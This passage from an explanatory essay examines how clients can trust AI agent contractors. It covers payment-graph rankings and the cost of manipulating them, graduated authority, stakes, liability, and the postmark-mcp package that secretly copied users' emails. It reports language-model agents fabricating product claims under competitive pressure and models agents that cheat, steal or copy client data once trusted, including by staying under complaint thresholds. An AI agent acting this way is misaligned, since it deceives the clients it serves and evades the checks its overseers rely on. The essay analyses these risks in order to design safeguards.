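Each link's capacity is the amount the payer has paid the provider on that link. The new provider's score is the maximum flow, which is the largest amount that can pass from the client to the new provider along all these paths combined without exceeding any link's capacity.

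Suppose the bicycle company has paid an invoicing agent $200. An attacker sets up a fake legal agent and 1,000 fake clients. Each fake client pays the invoicing agent one cent, $10 in total, and pays the fake legal agent $1,000. The attacker still has the million dollars because it owns both sides of those payments. But every path from the bicycle company has to pass through one of the one-cent links, so the fake agent's score is at most:

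1,000 × $0.01 = $10

One fake client paying the full $10 would produce the same score, so extra identities only add transaction fees, which averaged 1.7 cents per payment in the study. To beat an honest legal agent with a score of $50, the attacker would have to spend more than $50 at businesses the bicycle company already uses.

The score also can't exceed what the client has spent, so many providers may tie at that limit. This happened for 78% of the buyers in the study. Ramji and colleagues therefore prefer an "amplified" version, which gives more weight to a provider that several of these other customers have paid. Suppose the company has paid a supplier $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to that supplier and a new provider, and another has paid each of them $1. The plain score is $4. Because two customers have paid the new provider, the amplified version doubles the capacity of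 the company's $4 link to the supplier, raising the score to $8. The links between the supplier and its other customers keep their original capacity, so the fake agent's limit in the earlier example is still $10.

### How much manipulation costs

Ramji and colleagues collected records of 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million, made through the x402 payment protocol between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent. They calculated rankings from 90 days of these payments, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers paid a suitable new provider in that time, so the test covers an unusually active group. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidates each.

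They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider in first place, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers:

| Ranking based on | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
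| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting shared customers did, but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Manipulating it cost $8,259, which is 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. Overall usage was expensive to manipulate only for the few top providers, which had enormous numbers of payments.

An attacker may want to fool only one valuable client, which is much cheaper. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612. Taking first place in its ranking would cost an attacker $291 under the amplified method and $1.86 under the count of shared customers. If the battery supplier wanted to place a friendly reviewer in a €150,000 negotiation, it could easily afford either sum.

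The proof that fake identities can't raise the score assumes that the attacker controls no provider the client has already paid, and that no honest customer who shares a provider with the client has paid the attacker's agent. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a customer's payment would reflect real service, not manipulation. But a malicious agent can attract real customers by doing honest work first. Customers have usually paid even when they receive a terrible review, and the system can't record their complaints. The test likewise measured which provider buyers chose next, not whether that provider did good work.

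The system also needs payment records that anyone can read. If a competitor knew which blockchain address belonged to the bicycle company, it could see when the company hired a legal agent and how much it paid.

### What honest newcomers pay

A new provider has no score until somebody who shares a supplier with the client pays it, so an excellent new legal agent looks the same as a fake one that has spent nothing. In the 90-day test, 9% of buyers next paid a provider that no path had reached, and no version of the ranking could have recommended that provider. A new client has a similar problem because it has no past payments to start from. Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start with a list of vetted providers.

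In EigenTrust's simulations, members had a 10% chance of choosing a provider with a score of zero, which gave new providers an opportunity to prove themselves but also gave some work to attackers. Clients should try new agents only on jobs that reveal little, so a new legal agent would probably have to start with those jobs, at low prices, for companies that share suppliers with the clients it hopes to win.

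## Whether a good record justifies fewer safeguards

A contractor that starts with small, low-paid jobs will expect better terms once it has proved itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system called graduated authority, in which contractors that have earned little trust face strict constraints, such as a cap on each transaction's value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work "with minimal intervention".

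The main argument for graduated authority is that checking is expensive. Suppose a lawyer charges the bicycle company €300 to reread a standard purchase order, and a mistake in one would cost it €1,000. The check is worth paying for only if the chance of a mistake is above 30%. A contractor with no record has an estimated 50% chance of failing, so the company should pay for the check. A contractor with 48 good jobs out of 50 has an estimated chance of about 5.8%. The expected loss is €58, so a €300 check would waste money. The prospect of less supervision also gives contractors a reason to behave well.

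Tomašev and colleagues would give contractors with good records standing permissions only for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In fields such as healthcare, a contractor would get access just for the task at hand, sometimes only after a person had approved it. They also want "safety floors", which are checks on payments, health data and the like that nobody can skip to save time. These limits make sense because a record of 50 clean jobs can't rule out a disaster rate of nearly 6%.

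Even for routine work, the argument depends on three premises:

1. The record measures what the client cares about.
2. The contractor will behave in the next job as it did in the earlier ones.
3. Cheating would cost the contractor more than it would gain.

### Good work and copied data

An operator's record tends to include bad work but seldom shows whether the operator copied a client's documents. A lawyer who rereads a contract can see that the review missed a clause, but nobody at the bicycle company can see the operator copying the draft.

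Suppose the company starts with a 10% suspicion that the operator copies every draft, then sends it 50 jobs and sees no sign of copying. If *c* is the chance that copying one draft comes to light, the remaining suspicion is:

0.1 × (1 − *c*)⁵⁰ ÷ (0.1 × (1 − *c*)⁵⁰ + 0.9)

| Chance that copying one draft comes to light | Suspicion after 50 clean jobs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.6% |
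| 0 | 10% |

If copying almost never comes to light, 50 clean jobs are almost no evidence of confidentiality.

Unique email addresses planted in the drafts reveal copying only if someone writes to them. A defender of graduated authority could argue that they make copying easier to detect, but an operator who sells market data on battery prices would have no reason to email them.

A contractor's good record can justify relaxing some safeguards but not others. Having a lawyer reread every purchase order is expensive, so a good record for legal accuracy is a reason to pay for fewer rereadings. But the company would save very little by giving the contractor more data, because leaving the price ceiling out of the request costs almost nothing, and so does using a token that opens only one document.

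### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, the security company Koi disclosed that a software package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email service that companies use. Postmark said that the package was an impersonation and that the company had never published its own version on npm, the public library where users found this one.

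Koi counted 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. The emails still reached their intended recipients, so an assistant that rated the tool by its results would still have given it the highest rating.

Koi and Postmark both describe a developer who built up trust over those 15 versions, and Koi adds that the developer used a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects. But the package's own clean record lasted only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) also dates the malicious version to 17 September and puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi, which sells a product that screens such packages, assumed that a fifth of each week's downloads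 were in active use and guessed from this that about 300 organisations were affected.

The case is therefore poor evidence that attackers spend months earning trust before they strike. But it shows that a one-line change can end a run of clean versions, and that the number of versions is a bad measure of experience.

Users of postmark-mcp could at least have inspected one version and kept using it. The bicycle company can't do that with the legal-review agent unless the whole agent runs in sealed hardware. A rule about who may receive each email would have blocked the email copies that postmark-mcp sent. A list of approved network addresses would not have, because the copies went through Postmark's own service, which every user had to allow.

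Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic "circuit breaker" for sudden changes. If a contractor's reputation drops sharply or monitoring software flags odd behaviour, the system cancels the contractor's tokens and any it has passed to subcontractors. This limits the damage only after somebody notices the problem. Snyk reported the malicious version of postmark-mcp about eight days after its release, and installed copies kept forwarding email after the developer deleted the package from npm.

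### When honesty pays

Even a contractor that could cheat unnoticed for a while may decide that the risk isn't worth it. A simple condition for this uses six quantities:

- *G* is what the contractor gains by cheating once.
- *d* is the probability that somebody detects it.
- *V* is the future profit the contractor expects under its current identity.
- *V*₀ is the future profit it would expect under a new identity.
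- *K* is the cost of setting up the new identity.
- *S* is the stake, money that it deposited and would forfeit.

A contractor that gets caught loses *V*, recovers *V*₀ by starting again, and pays *K* and *S*. Honesty therefore pays if:

*G* ≤ *d* × (*V* − *V*₀ + *K* + *S*)

Suppose a contractor has no stake and an identity worth €1,000, which it could replace for €20 with one worth €700. If the chance of detection is 50%, the largest bribe it should refuse is 0.5 × (1,000 − 700 + 20) = €160. It should therefore refuse a €100 bribe but accept a €500 one. To make it refuse €500, the client would need a stake of €680, since 0.5 × (320 + 680) = 500.

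| Change to the example | Largest gain that honesty can withstand without a stake | Stake needed against a gain of €500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | €160 | €680 |
| Detection falls to 5% | €16 | €9,680 |
| A new identity is worth nothing | €510 | None |
| The operator plans to leave the market anyway | €0 | €1,000 |

Graduated authority changes several of these quantities at once. Suppose a good record doubles the value of the contractor's identity to €2,000. With detection still at 50%, the limit rises from €160 to €660. But if the client also relaxes its checks and detection falls to 10%, the limit drops to €132. The contractor then has less reason to be honest than it had before earning the good record, and wider access has probably increased what it could steal. The client could avoid this by rewarding a good record with more work or better pay while checking as often as before.

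The condition is a simplification. It covers only a single decision by a contractor that weighs costs and benefits correctly and keeps its gain even when caught. It doesn't cover hijacked agents, because their attackers don't lose the identity or the stake.

### How a better reputation can increase temptation

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out a fuller model in which the gain from cheating grows with reputation. An agent's rating and the depth of its track record determine how much business clients entrust to it. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of what it is handling and continues from a worse position. It compares two values:

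honesty = fee − cost of good work − cost of tying up the stake + β × value of its next position

cheating = amount it can steal − stake − reset cost + β × value of its position afterwards

The number β, between 0 and 1, is how much a euro in the next period is worth to the agent today. It is closer to 1 when jobs arrive often.

More business raises both values, so reputation disciplines the agent and tempts it. In the simplest case, each job hardly changes the agent's reputation and there is no stake. A better reputation then makes cheating more tempting if:

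share of the business it can steal > fee rate ÷ (1 − β)

A better reputation makes an agent more honest only if its future fees are worth more than what it could steal now. In the paper's standard settings, the agent earns a 6% fee and can steal 70% of one period's business. If β, the weight the agent gives to income one period later, is 0.9, collecting the fee forever is worth 60% of one period's business. This is less than the agent could steal, so temptation grows with reputation. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth 120%, and a better reputation strengthens honesty.

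The table applies the simplest case to an agent with a β of 0.9. It leaves out the cost of good work and assumes that resetting costs €50, a new identity attracts €10 of business per period, and tying up a stake costs 3% of its value per period.

| Business per period | Stake | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | None | €120 | €95 |
| €1,000 | None | €600 | €655 |
| €1,000 | €100 | €570 | €555 |

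Without a stake, this agent stays honest until it handles about €446 per period, then cheats. Its motives never change. Honesty on small jobs was really in its interest, but that record is a poor guide to how it would treat large ones.

A stake of 10% is enough to keep the agent honest here, but Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake makes honest business less profitable and can reduce the effort an agent puts into its work. Effort also falls as the agent's rating rises, because the agent has less to gain from an even higher rating, though a deeper track record increases effort. A client that stops checking quality once a contractor reaches the top rating may stop just as the contractor starts putting in less effort.

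They also find that cheating is generally worthwhile in more situations when an agent keeps its identity and part of its record afterwards than when it has to start again. A market should therefore not let years of good ratings reduce the penalty for a proven theft.

The model doesn't include a probability of detection, so it treats cheating as always damaging the agent's position. This fits an agent that vanishes with a client's money much better than one that quietly copies a contract. The temptation to copy would be stronger than the model implies. Gatta and colleagues also haven't tested the model on real agents' behaviour.

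### The burden on newcomers

One way to deter cheating is to make new identities nearly worthless, but this also hurts honest newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study how much of this harm a market can avoid.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets two points and the victim loses one, while two cheaters get nothing. If players can't change their names, everyone can cooperate, because a cheater's next partner will punish it. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Established players can prevent this by making all newcomers "pay dues" through a period of bad treatment, so that a good name becomes worth keeping.

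Under a kinder arrangement, players would distrust newcomers only when an established player has just cheated. But one malicious player or accidental slip would be enough to trigger the distrust. The paper proves that in a large market with a few such players or slips, no stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

This supports the lower levels of graduated authority. Giving newcomers small jobs and strict oversight reduces *V*₀. In the earlier example, reducing *V*₀ from €700 to zero raised the limit from €160 to €510. A market can keep that benefit without relaxing its checks on established contractors.

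An entry fee is an alternative to dues. In the same example, raising the cost of a new identity from €20 to €700 would protect a €500 job as well as the €680 stake does. But unlike the stake, the fee is never returned to an honest contractor, and it excludes anyone who expects to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also propose an issuer that gives each person only one pseudonym per market, without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the issuer would have to give one pseudonym to each operator, not each agent, since an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

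### Penalties that rise with reputation

Graduated authority means less scrutiny for trusted contractors. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026 preprint, dated 2027) argues that penalties should then become harsher, because each act of cheating by a trusted seller is less likely to draw a complaint.

They studied language-model agents that write product listings for competing shops. Even when told to be honest, the agents had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure. Fabrication here means the share of the claims an agent adds that the product's full record doesn't support. The marketplace can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. The researchers' penalty, which reduces a seller's reputation, is:

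penalty = *c* × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. Sellers with complaint rates below 7.5% face no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. At a complaint rate of 12.5%, a seller with no reputation loses 0.05*c* and a seller with a perfect one loses 0.23*c*, or 4.6 times as much. The added 3.6 comes from an assumption about how quickly scrutiny fades as reputation grows, which the researchers did not measure.

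The simulation used markets of 30 sellers, catalogues with 793,678 real products, and four models that are now old. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under a version of the Beta system. The penalty also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with every model.

However, the penalty on its own barely changed what the agents wrote. It protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. The agents became more honest only when the software added a short note after each fall in their score, asking them to reconsider what might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty. With the note and a memory of past falls, fabrication dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. Without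 the memory, agents resumed fabricating once their scores recovered.

The honesty condition therefore can't be applied directly to a language model. Somebody has to make the agent respond to its losses, and a client can't tell whether a contractor's operator has done so. An operator that watches its revenue might change the agent's instructions without being asked, but the experiment didn't include operators.

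The penalty also depends on victims complaining. A careful liar can fabricate little enough to stay under the threshold, although this did little harm in the researchers' main setting. The method stops working when cheated buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. Clients whose contracts an operator has copied are in roughly that position, because they don't know about the copying.

### Stakes and deposits

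A client that can't rely on reputation can require a deposit from the contractor. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, the contractor deposits a stake before it starts, and the client has a fixed period to challenge the work by depositing a matching sum. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money. If the bicycle company discovered a bad liability clause two years later, the contractor would already have its stake back, and only its reputation would suffer.

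*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which treats fees and clients' funds separately. An escrow account holds the contractor's fee until the work passes an evaluation. If the job involves moving the client's money, the contractor also posts collateral before receiving that money, and the client can buy cover from an underwriter. The paper compares this to the performance bonds that governments require from contractors. Withholding the fee alone would do little to deter serious cheating, since a contractor won't turn down a €500 bribe to protect a €30 fee.

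*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) bases an agent's spending limit on certification instead of completed jobs. This would stop an agent from earning a high limit through many easy jobs, though a certificate can go out of date as quickly as a record of past jobs. The paper also suggests that agents deposit computing credits, which they would forfeit if they fell to a lower tier, but it leaves the detailed design to future work.

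### Contracts and legal liability

A contract can replace a stake if the client can sue. The contractor then doesn't have to tie up money in advance, and the damages can match the actual loss. But they deter cheating only to the extent that the client is likely to collect them:

equivalent stake = chance of collecting × damages

If the client is certain to collect, €680 in damages deters as well as a €680 stake. If the client has only a one-in-ten chance of collecting, the damages must be €6,800 to deter equally. That chance is close to zero when the operator is anonymous. When the operator is foreign, the client might know whom to sue but decide that a lawsuit abroad would cost more than it could recover. Liability also doesn't improve detection, so it is as weak as a stake against copying that nobody notices.

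Operators can also escape responsibility for past failures by starting again. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that copies itself and obtains fresh credentials to a "phoenix company", which people set up to avoid an old company's liabilities. The paper suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. It also notes that different firms may supply an agent's base model, further training and data, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a failure.

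Subcontracting adds another difficulty because the bicycle company has no contract with the translation agent. Tomašev and colleagues would hold the legal-review agent's side responsible for the translator's mistakes and let it recover the money from the translator. In long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Accepting liability is only useful if whoever accepts it can pay.

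For the battery contract, these differences could matter more than the agent's record. Suppose the supplier offers the reviewer €20,000 for a favourable report. With the figures from the first example, an unknown operator would need a stake of €39,680 to make refusing the bribe worthwhile, which is unrealistic for a job that pays €30. An established law firm in the company's own country might need no stake, because its practice is worth far more than the bribe and the company could sue it.
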